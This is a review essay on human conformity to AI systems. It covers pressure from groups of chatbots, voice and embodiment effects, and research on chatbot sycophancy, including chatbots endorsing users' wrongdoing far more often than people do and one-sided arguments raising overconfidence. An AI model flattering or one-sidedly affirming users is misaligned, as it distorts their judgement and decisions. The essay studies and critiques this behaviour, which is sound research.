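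Participants reported at least as much pressure from five agents as from one, but their opinions did not shift significantly more. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, a tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. They did not measure reactance, and one of their results counts against this explanation. Of the participants who disagreed with five agents, 37% said their opinion had changed at least somewhat, compared with 29% for three agents and 18% for one. With about 30 people per group, the lack of a clear difference may be due to chance.

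*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding more one-sided persuaders made people feel alienated and lowered the rate of persuasion. The number of machines at which pressure starts to backfire is unknown, and probably depends on how openly they act as a bloc.

Song's results seem to contradict Tsuchiya and Baba's, since extra agents increased social pressure in Song's experiment but served mainly as evidence in Tsuchiya and Baba's. The difference between the tasks explains much of this. Tsuchiya and Baba's task, judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, has a correct answer, and several programs that agree might be right. Nobody can check whether self-driving cars should be allowed, which was a question in Song's experiment, so the agreement of five chatbots is weak evidence. Song's agents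 also talked to the participant and to one another, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers only displayed a prediction with an explanation.

Neither experiment tested pressure from a group of people, so they cannot show whether three chatbots exert as much pressure as three humans would. An experimenter could test this by repeating Song's conversations and telling half the participants that the other speakers were people, while keeping the arguments and the number of speakers the same for everyone.

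### Groups of people and machines

Many real groups will include both people and machines. Qin and colleagues studied one robot among several humans. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of machines from none to three quarters. Participants described the same abstract shape in each of 40 rounds. Each round, the software paired them at random, showed each player the other's description and scored how similar the two descriptions were. Players did not know whether a partner was a person or a language model.

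Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity of everyone's descriptions in the final round. Agreement was 0.70 in an all-human group and 0.75 when one member in eight was an AI agent. It fell to 0.53 when a third of the members were agents, then rose to 0.59 at half and 0.73 at three quarters.

The two peaks came about differently. Groups with few agents settled on human descriptions, which often compared the shape to a sitting rabbit. Groups that were three quarters agents settled on lists of triangles and squares. About 80% of descriptions compared the shape to an object or living thing in the groups with few agents, but only 5% did in the groups that were three quarters agents. Whenever agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs.

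The agents were influential partly because they all ran on the same model. Their descriptions were therefore much alike before the game began, and they changed less from round to round than people's did. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions. A person who met several agents in a row would have heard much the same phrase from each and could easily have taken it for the group's convention.

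Chen and colleagues also found that people at first avoided phrases from partners they suspected were AI, then adopted them as those phrases became common. They describe this as conformity pressure, but the game rewarded players for matching one another, so using the most common phrase was also the best way to score. This is closer to coordination, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, than to denying what one sees. The group with the fewest agents had only three, so the small rise in agreement there may not be reliable.

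In another version, the researchers instructed the agents to keep their own wording. This made the group agree less but gave the agents more influence over the ideas it still agreed on. Instructing the agents to adopt their partners' wording reduced that influence and did not significantly change how much the group agreed.

### Watching a machine change its mind

Machines can also influence people by switching sides. Lee and Lee included a third group in which one agent opposed the participant from the start and the two supporters later joined it, one after the other. On factual claims, participants' confidence rose late in the conversation and ended higher than in the group where one agent objected throughout and both supporters stayed on the participant's side. When agents switch one by one, it can look like evidence is accumulating even if nobody has said anything new. But some participants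 found the unexplained switches suspicious and became more resistant.

Sasaki and Inaba tested the effect of seeing one AI persuaded by another, with 480 people in Japan. An AI persuader encouraged each participant to eat more regularly or more healthily. In three of the four groups, it also tried to persuade a second AI named Yuu. Yuu was sceptical for two turns, then either agreed in the third or remained unconvinced. Some participants had chatted with Yuu about their habits beforehand.

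Participants' acceptance jumped in the third turn if Yuu accepted the persuader's advice, but did not rise significantly in that turn if Yuu remained unconvinced. Among participants who had chatted with Yuu, attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu accepted the advice than when it did not. An unconvinced Yuu also made the persuader 0.36 points less effective than it was alone.

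A converted Yuu was not significantly better than no Yuu. The reported differences imply that it did about 0.27 points better when participants had chatted with it first, and about 0.16 points worse when they had not. The safest conclusion is that a sceptical companion makes a persuader less effective, and that converting the companion removes this effect. Sasaki and Inaba did not put a person in Yuu's place, so the experiment does not show whether a human companion would have had more influence.

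Chatting with Yuu beforehand had a significant effect of its own. When Yuu switched to agreeing, attitudes changed 0.43 points more among people who had already talked with it than among those who had not. Sasaki and Inaba attribute this to familiarity or trust. But the chat also added five turns of conversation about exercise, sleep or cleaning, which may have made participants more inclined to improve their habits, whoever they were talking to.

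## Voice, body and manner

People might conform more to a machine that resembles a person than to one that only prints text. This is difficult to test because human-like features tend to occur together. A humanoid robot has a body, a face and a voice. It may also look at people while they answer, and they may suspect that somebody is operating it. If a robot influences people more than a chatbot does, any of these could be the reason.

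*Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) draws on the psychologist Blascovich's theory that virtual people influence us more when we feel we are in company. According to the theory, this feeling grows if we believe a real person controls them or if they behave realistically. The theory makes most sense for normative influence, since someone who only wants the right answer has little reason to care whether its source seems human. But human-likeness could also increase informational influence, for instance if a fluent voice makes an assistant seem more knowledgeable.

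### Voice

In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) kept a virtual assistant's words the same but varied their delivery. In an online quiz, 163 people answered 20 multiple-choice general knowledge questions, with 30 seconds for each. After each answer, they received a hint from the assistant and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned 55 people to written hints, 54 to a synthetic voice and 54 to recordings of an actor. The actor did not know which questions the hints belonged to, and sometimes added an "oh" or "uhm" to sound natural.

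The assistant never confirmed an answer. Its hints were often true but misleading, and some only expressed doubt. When people correctly answered that the Olympic flag has five rings, the assistant said that the rings represent continents and that there are seven continents. When people correctly named Earth as the third planet from the Sun, it said it thought they were wrong.

People changed their answers on 19.4% of questions with written hints, 23.1% with the synthetic voice and 30.0% with the human voice. The difference between written hints and the human voice was statistically significant, but it could plausibly be anywhere from one to 20 percentage points. The synthetic voice did not differ significantly from either.

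The direct comparison between the two voices is compatible with no difference in influence. Schreuter and colleagues argue that the voices must differ because only the human one had significantly more influence than text, but that does not follow. They do cite a similar quiz, published by Lee in 2010, in which people conformed more to a human-sounding voice than to a robotic one.

The percentages overstate conformity. They include every change of answer, and no group answered twice without hints, so some people may just have had second thoughts. Some hints also gave people a good reason to switch. For example, anyone who thought Asia had the most countries learned that Africa has 54. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates because everyone received the same hints.

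It is unclear which kind of influence the human voice increased. Schreuter and colleagues think that people followed the assistant mainly because it seemed credible, and that some may also have identified with a voice like their own. Credibility would make the influence informational, while a wish to stay on good terms with the voice would be closer to normative influence. People may also have taken in a spoken hint that they would have skimmed on a screen. The experiment did not measure any of these possible causes.

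A human manner does not always make a machine more influential. Schreuter and colleagues describe research by Goetz and colleagues in which people were more willing to follow a robot's instructions when its way of speaking suited the task, playful for a simple task and serious for a serious one.

### Eye contact and faces

Asch told his confederates not to look straight at the participant, so a human group can evidently exert pressure without eye contact. In their headset experiment with briefly shown lines, Kyrlitsias and colleagues tested whether eye contact adds to the pressure from virtual people. For 20 of the 38 participants, the four virtual people turned their heads towards whoever was answering, including the participant. For the other 18, they stared straight ahead.

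Participants who received eye contact felt more strongly that they were with the virtual people, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and were less confident in their own answers, but they did not conform significantly more. Across all participants, the virtual people's wrong answers added an average of 1.47 errors on six cards. The article gives averages of 1.5 with eye contact and 1 without, but the second figure should probably be about 1.4, since the overall average would otherwise be below 1.47.

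Kyrlitsias and colleagues regard the conformity as informational and suggest that participants may have considered a computer reliable at comparing lengths whether or not it seemed alive. This would explain why eye contact changed participants' feelings but not their answers. The explanation is reasonable, but with so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on their answers. The researchers also did not ask participants whether they thought a person or a computer controlled the figures.

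Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen combined 25 studies of computer interfaces and found that adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results. Human-like figures affected people's questionnaire answers more than their memory or performance on a task. This fits Tsuchiya and Baba's finding that photographs and personal names did not make a panel of AI advisers significantly more influential, although the 25 studies were not about conformity.

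### Believing that a person is in control

Kyrlitsias and colleagues suggested that a sense of company might matter more on questions where people seem more reliable than computers, such as moral ones. Bocian and colleagues studied moral judgements. In their first study, 103 students in Poland worked at home, reading 20 short descriptions of behaviour and judging whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. The descriptions included a woman spanking her child for poor grades and a man talking loudly on the phone in a cinema. About two weeks later, each student judged the same people aloud in a room with three confederates, who answered first and always contradicted the student's earlier answer. Students changed 43% of their judgements.

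In the second study, 138 students in Britain gave their second set of answers wearing a virtual-reality headset, seated with three virtual people. The researchers told 70 of the students that fellow participants in other rooms controlled the virtual people, and told the other 68 that new algorithms controlled them. Those told they faced people changed 30% of their judgements, and those told they faced AI changed 26%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ranges from one percentage point less conformity to people to nine points more.

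This is weak evidence that people treat humans and AI alike. The two groups reported feeling about equally present in the virtual room and found it about equally realistic, so the instructions may have made little impression. Both groups saw the same figures, which sat almost still and never spoke, and whose verdicts appeared as text on a whiteboard. The data are also from 2019 and early 2020, when few people had talked with a capable chatbot.

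Neither study had a control group that answered twice without pressure. Because the other group members always contradicted the earlier answer, every change of mind counted as conformity. Bocian and colleagues cite research in which moral judgements made about a week apart had a correlation (r) of 0.6 to 0.7. If the students' judgements were equally stable, and divided evenly between good and bad, the share that would change without pressure is (1 − r)/2, or 15% to 20%. The virtual groups would then account for only about 6 to 15 percentage points. This estimate is rough because Bocian and colleagues chose ambiguous behaviour, which people may judge less consistently.

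Students changed 13 percentage points more of their judgements when they sat with real people than when they were in virtual reality with figures they believed people controlled. This difference was larger than the one between virtual figures they believed people controlled and those they believed AI controlled. Bocian and colleagues attribute the 13-point difference to the stronger social presence of real people. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of physical presence, because the two studies took place in different countries, and students spoke their answers in one and pressed a button in the other, which may have felt less public.

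Bocian and colleagues lean towards an informational explanation for the conformity, partly because they doubt that people wanted an AI to accept them, but whether people want this is the question at issue. Their better argument is that, with real people, students conformed less on bad manners than on most of the moral violations, perhaps because bad manners were easier to judge. The students did not judge the descriptions a third time in private, so it is impossible to tell whether they had changed their minds or were only going along with the group.

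Other research suggests that believing that a human is in control affects what people feel more than what they do. Bocian and colleagues describe an experiment by Swinth and Blascovich in which participants played blackjack in a virtual casino, first alone and then beside two other players whose bets set a norm. Participants followed the norm equally whether they believed that people or computers controlled the other players.

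Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss pooled 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. People who believed that a person controlled a virtual figure felt more strongly that they were in company, by 0.65 standard deviations, and judged the figure more favourably, by 0.30. The pooled studies showed no effect on how people behaved towards it. Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that who seems to be in control matters for deliberate responses but not automatic behaviour. Conformity is hard to place in either category because it is behaviour, but the participants who conformed most in the eye-contact experiment also said the others had influenced them, so they were at least partly aware of it.

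### A robot that people have met

In the experiments with the humanoid robot iCub, participants met the robot and then did the task in a different room from it. The experiments therefore tested the effect of believing that the robot was their partner, and could not show the effect of having its body nearby.

Zonca and colleagues found that participants moved 35% of the way from their own estimate towards a robot's, 26% towards a computer's and 23% towards an unseen person's. The difference between the robot's influence and the person's shrank from about 15 percentage points at the start to nine at the end. They analysed the same participants from the robot and computer conditions in their article on reciprocity, so that article does not independently confirm that the robot had more influence than the computer.

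The influence of both machines seems to have been mainly informational. Participants followed the robot or computer more if they thought it was accurate compared with themselves, but their ratings of a human partner's accuracy did not predict how far they followed that person. When the partner's estimate differed from theirs by 20% of the correct length, participants gave it less weight than when the two estimates matched, by about nine percentage points for the computer, six for the robot and one for the person.

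Zonca and colleagues take this to mean that a partner's influence depends less on apparent reliability and more on social norms as the partner becomes more human-like. The order of the three partners fits that idea, but each group had only 25 people. Participants may also have interpreted disagreement differently depending on the partner, for example by assuming that a computer with a very different answer had malfunctioned but that a person had simply seen the dots differently.

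The reciprocity experiment, in which participants and the machine took turns making the final decision, tested normative influence more directly. Zonca and colleagues found that people did not reciprocate a machine's yielding as they would a person's. With both the robot and the computer, participants followed the yielding version about two percentage points less than the stubborn one, a difference that could be due to chance.

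The researchers then tested whether participants were conforming to keep their partner's goodwill. Before the last set of trials, participants learned that the machine would make 11 final decisions in a row, that they would then make 11 themselves, and that the experiment would end there, so they had nothing more to gain from being agreeable. Their movement towards the robot's answers fell by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the computer. Only the drop for the robot was significant, but the two drops did not differ significantly from each other, so this is not good evidence that people had been conforming to keep the robot's goodwill.

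Human-likeness may even have reduced what people learned from the robot. Participants who watched the computer revise its answers became more accurate in their own first estimates and went on to follow it slightly more, but those paired with the robot did neither. The meeting with the robot was short and scripted, so it was a limited test of what a robot's manner can do. Zonca and colleagues acknowledge that a more emotional meeting, or a robot in view during the task, could strengthen the social effects or cancel them.

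### Whether human-likeness is necessary

Schreuter and colleagues doubt that people care much about a machine's approval, as do Bocian and colleagues. A machine may have to resemble a person before it can exert normative pressure. The differences between computer, robot and person in Zonca's experiment give this idea some support. So does the research on past tenses by Beckner and colleagues, whose robots used the recorded voices of the human confederates but lacked the confederates' influence.

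That research also shows that a human voice is not enough to make people conform. A face, a name and a glance are not enough either, since the adults tested by Vollmer and colleagues resisted robots that had all three. Qin and colleagues found that a robot could create normative conformity in adults, but only tested it as part of a mostly human group.

Experiments in which people felt pressure from text alone count against the stronger claim that human-likeness is necessary. Song's participants knew that all the chatbots were AI but still reported more pressure from five than from one, although their opinions did not move significantly further. In Liel and Zalmanson's study, online workers followed an AI that only recommended labels for images, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it. Pressure from people does not require a body or a voice either. Deutsch and Gerard's participants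 sat behind partitions, but the promise of a group prize still made them conform more.

People can therefore feel pressure from a machine that has no body or voice. A human manner might still be necessary, because Song's chatbots took turns, argued and praised one another much as people do. The image-labelling AI, however, had no such manner. If the workers' discomfort was about the AI and not the employer who provided it, people can feel normative pressure from a machine with no human features.

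## Praise and agreement from a machine

In Asch's experiments, a single ally helped people hold on to a correct answer. A chatbot that agrees with its user may offer similar support, even when the user is wrong. People may therefore keep a wrong answer because a machine agrees with them, as well as abandon a correct one because it disagrees.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about leaving their job, and it replies that the plan is brave and well thought out. They may take this as a capable adviser's opinion and become more certain, which would be informational influence. The compliment may also make them like and trust the chatbot, and so follow its advice on another matter, such as where to invest their savings. Praise can also work as a reward. Someone whose budgeting app congratulates them for recording their spending may do so again next month without having changed their mind about anything.

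Most of the recent experiments have measured people's confidence and trust just after a single conversation. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that repeated praise could raise both, and that people may then check a chatbot's answers less.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Users are often right and sometimes deserve praise, so agreement alone is not sycophancy, and researchers need a standard for how much agreement would have been appropriate.

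Agreement is simplest to judge when a question has a correct answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. Under this pressure, the model's accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions, 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when they told it to put agreement and validation first.

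Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers check whether the model's answer follows the user's stated view. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% when told to put accuracy first. In another test, researchers ask the model for feedback on the same piece of writing and vary whether the user claims to have written it.

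These tests miss some of the agreement that matters in personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In its example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". The chatbot contradicts the user but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear. Such cases have no answer key, so Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots' replies with people's.

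### Flattering computers and a disapproving robot

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. Some received praise they believed was based on their work, some received praise they had been told was unrelated to their work, and the rest received neutral feedback. People who knew the praise was unrelated to their work still felt better about their performance and rated the computer more highly than those who received neutral feedback. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

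Each group had about 14 people, so a difference between two groups had to be around 0.8 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. The effects were therefore either large or overestimated. They were effects on feelings and ratings, so they don't show whether flattery would have changed a decision.

Fogg and Nass concluded that people respond to flattery from computers as they do to flattery from people. Their study had no group praised by a person, so the conclusion rests on a comparison with earlier research. Knowing that praise is insincere does not fully protect people from human flatterers either. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* describes even obviously manipulative compliments as remarkably effective.

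Jaap Ham and Cees Midden, at Eindhoven University of Technology, measured participants' behaviour during washing tasks on a simulated washing machine, where their choices could save energy. *The persuasive effects of positive and negative social feedback* describes a version in which an iCat, a small robot with a cat-like face, expressed approval or disapproval of participants' energy use. Other participants received only factual feedback about how much energy they were using.

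In *A robot that says bad!* (2009), Ham and Midden found that a robot's feedback changed behaviour more than factual feedback did, even when the factual feedback included an evaluation. Evaluation alone therefore did not explain the robot's influence. Disapproval had more effect than approval. Their later article, *A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* (2014), again found the strongest effect for the robot's disapproval, especially when the washing tasks were similar.

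This is better evidence for the effect of criticism than for the effect of praise. But the task may have favoured criticism, because someone who hears that their energy use is low has little reason to change it. Praise might be better at maintaining a good habit than at starting one. The robot may also have made people feel watched. Midden (2013) raised this possibility in *Persuasive Tech to Promote Sustainable Behavior* by comparing a social agent with a picture of eyes.

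### How much more often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which have since had successors. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice and calculated how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

Endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

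The article states that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which understates the difference. According to counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, people endorsed 39.1% of actions and the models endorsed 87.4% on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. A 49% relative increase would have put the models' rate at about 58%. The Decoder also reported the gap in percentage points.

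The figure of 49 seems to be an average of this gap and two other results. One comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts. The other result comes from 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these, and the researchers report no human rate for comparison. A relative increase from zero is undefined, so the 49 only makes sense as percentage points.

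The endorsement rate also excludes most of the replies, because they took no explicit position. If those are included, the preprint's counts show that people endorsed the user's actions in 12% of replies and disapproved in 19%, while the models endorsed them in 25% and disapproved in 3%. The gap in endorsement rates between models and people therefore comes at least as much from the models disapproving less often as from their approving more often.

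The human replies came from professional advice columnists and popular Reddit comments. Both may be blunter than the friends or relatives a user would otherwise ask, so these figures may overstate how much a chatbot's replies differ from theirs.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test the effects of such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In one scenario, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the other experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

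Afterwards, participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were when the AI took the participant's side than when it did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
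|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Judging from the reported margins of error, the live conversation changed people's belief that they were right by about 0.6 standard deviations and their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.25.

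Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 50% of messages after the AI had defended them and in 75% after it had criticised them.

After the live conversation, people rated the chatbot that agreed with them 8% higher on competence and 9% higher on integrity than people rated the critical chatbot, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair, about as often as people described the critical one that way.

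In the experiment with labels, all participants read replies written by an AI, but half believed that a person had written them. That half trusted the writer more and rated the advice more highly, yet the label made no detectable difference to how far the reply changed participants' judgement of the conflict. An experiment of this size could miss a modest difference, but agreement from an AI seems to have influenced their judgement about as much as the same words from a human stranger.

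It is less clear how much of the effect came from agreement. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". As with Franzen and Mader's questions about Swiss politics, the result is the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions. The agreeable chatbot may have made people more convinced they were right, the critical one may have made them less convinced, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

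### Advice on 30 kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who decided on their own. Each of the 1,510 American participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing for a year and estimating a tax bill. Most of the ten affected their pay. For each task, participants read about the decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first discussed it with a chatbot for about three minutes.

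The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Conlon and Schwardmann gave the ordinary version instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. For a more sycophantic version, they added an instruction to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. They measured sycophancy mainly by the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning, which averaged 62% for the ordinary version and 77% for the more sycophantic one. In each of the 30 tasks, the ordinary version also, on average, agreed with participants more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

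To see how this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions. In the task about sharing money, for example, some leaned towards giving a lot and others towards giving little or nothing. If the chatbot pushed everyone further in the direction they already favoured, the gap between the two groups' final choices should have grown. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

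Instead, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides' choices by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without a chatbot. Both sides moved by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.03 smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the change. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone whose choice already matched their leaning could only switch to the other option. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for those tasks, the reduction was 0.13.

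The chatbot seems to have influenced people mainly by giving them information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also shrank more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. How long people chatted made no detectable difference, which suggests that extra time to think was not the reason.

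Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people expect a chatbot to be agreeable and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot endorses 95% of good plans and 75% of bad ones, and a user thinks their plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If the user knows these rates, an endorsement raises the probability that the plan is good from 50% to only 56%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75). An objection lowers it to 17%. Because objections are much rarer than endorsements, the two effects cancel out, and such users are on average no more confident after the advice than before.

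A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot endorses only 25% of bad plans would, after the same endorsement, put the probability that the plan is good at 79%, and so become overconfident. On this account, sycophancy does harm when people underestimate how much of it there is.

The idea that people correct for flattery fits the weaker result for the more sycophantic version. It also fits the finding that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned what to expect. But frequent users could differ from others in many ways, and the experiment did not directly test whether people were making this correction.

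### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their original position than a less agreeable one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a more sycophantic chatbot moved people's choices about 0.09 standard deviations back towards their initial leanings, compared with the ordinary version. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects, but they compared more extreme chatbots, one that justified the user's behaviour and one that condemned it.

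The studies do not conflict, because Cheng and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more stubborn than they would be without one. Their agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, but everyone in their experiments read or heard an AI's opinion about a conflict.

Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison for a wide range of decisions, but none of their tasks involved admitting to having hurt someone. A chatbot can explain tax rules that the user has overlooked, but in a quarrel it has only one person's account, so it has less information to offset its agreement. In Cheng's live experiment, fewer than one in ten of the agreeable chatbot's messages considered the other person's perspective.

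This difference in subject is a plausible reason to expect more harm in personal conflicts, but the evidence is indirect. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved moral choices, such as how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser, and the chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in these tasks as in the others. They still accept that sycophancy might entrench people's views on questions closer to their identity.

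Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most with money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues mainly recorded intentions. People may apologise later despite feeling less willing to, or intend to apologise and never do it. In the live experiment, the effect on willingness to repair the relationship was less than half as large, in standard deviations, as the effect on people's belief that they were right. The effect on actual apologies could be even smaller.

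The findings on what users want also seem to conflict. Cheng's participants preferred the agreeable chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, 398 people discussed policies or improved emails with one of four versions of a chatbot. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version, but rated the more sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. This helps to reconcile the earlier results, because users seem to dislike a critical chatbot without wanting more agreement than chatbots already provide.

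If so, companies have little reason to make chatbots either more or less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models and found that every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, with no upward trend since 2024.

### Praise without the arguments

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann tested praise alone. In Cheng's experiments, the agreeable replies told people that they were in the right and explained why. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot offered more compliments, more agreement and a larger share of supporting arguments. Of the three, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on people's choices, and compliments were the weakest predictor.

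Research on political opinions supports the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The researchers attributed this to a one-sided presentation of facts, and attributed people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in these experiments, which were not instructed to agree or disagree, did not affect attitudes.

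One-sided evidence can mislead people even without compliments. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number task. In the original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" may test only examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. These also fit the real rule, any three numbers in ascending order, so they can never show that the guess is too narrow.

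If a chatbot gives a person only examples that fit their guess about a rule, the guess seems more likely to be right, but the person is no closer to finding the actual rule. Batista and Griffiths found that people became more confident after using an ordinary GPT model with no instructions to be sycophantic.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that separately varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it adapted its opinion to the user's, to isolate the effect of praise. Agreement without compliments increased trust, but people's attitudes to self-driving cars, one of the topics they were asked about, hardly changed.

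Fogg and Nass also varied praise without giving people arguments, but they measured feelings and ratings. Ham and Midden measured behaviour, but their robot's approval also told people that their energy use was low. There is therefore good evidence that praise can make people feel better about themselves and a machine, but little evidence that it changes their decisions. Some developers have adopted a rule against flattery, but this would do little to stop a chatbot from mentioning only the facts that favour the user's plan.

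Praise might matter more over months of use than in a few minutes of conversation. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, says in the Scientific American article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. This may do little harm if users learn to discount the praise at the same rate. The danger is greater when the flattery increases so gradually that users keep trusting it as much as they did at the start.

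## Disagreement from a single machine

People usually talk to one chatbot at a time, so when it contradicts them they have no majority to join. A single human opponent had almost no effect in Asch's line task, but his participants could see the right answer. To someone who is unsure, one objection is a sign that they may have made a mistake. Keeping their answer can also be slightly awkward, especially if the machine repeats its objection or asks for an explanation.

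### A second opinion on a glimpsed image

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile.

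The robot disagreed on half of the 12 rounds, whether or not the participant was right, so its opinion was worthless as advice. Participants did not know this, because the robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process such images, and nobody told them the correct answers. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

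| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Confidence of those who kept their answer after agreement | +16 points | +16 points |
| Confidence of those who kept their answer after disagreement | −9 points | −8 points |

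Confidence rose more after agreement than it fell after disagreement, but this does not show that agreement is the stronger influence. The fall was measured only among people who kept their answers. Their initial confidence ratings averaged about 66, compared with about 50 for people who switched. Most of the people whom disagreement could have shaken badly had switched, so the measured fall leaves them out.

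People who switched to the robot's answer did not become much more confident. Their confidence stayed at about 48 in the laboratory and rose from 50 to 54 online. They seem to have treated the robot's answer as the better of two uncertain guesses.

Accuracy did fall, but by less than the table suggests, because the loss occurred only on the rounds where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, it would be about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. Participants also kept some of their judgement, since the laboratory averages imply that when the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The online averages imply the opposite pattern, which conflicts with the article's statistical analysis, so one of those figures may be wrong.

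In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians. A machine may therefore be less able to talk people into causing harm than out of it. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they do not show whether a person who disagreed at random would have had as much influence.

### What the robot's manner added

In the laboratory, about half the participants sat near a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and the rest saw a projection of it at the same size. This made no detectable difference to how often they conformed.

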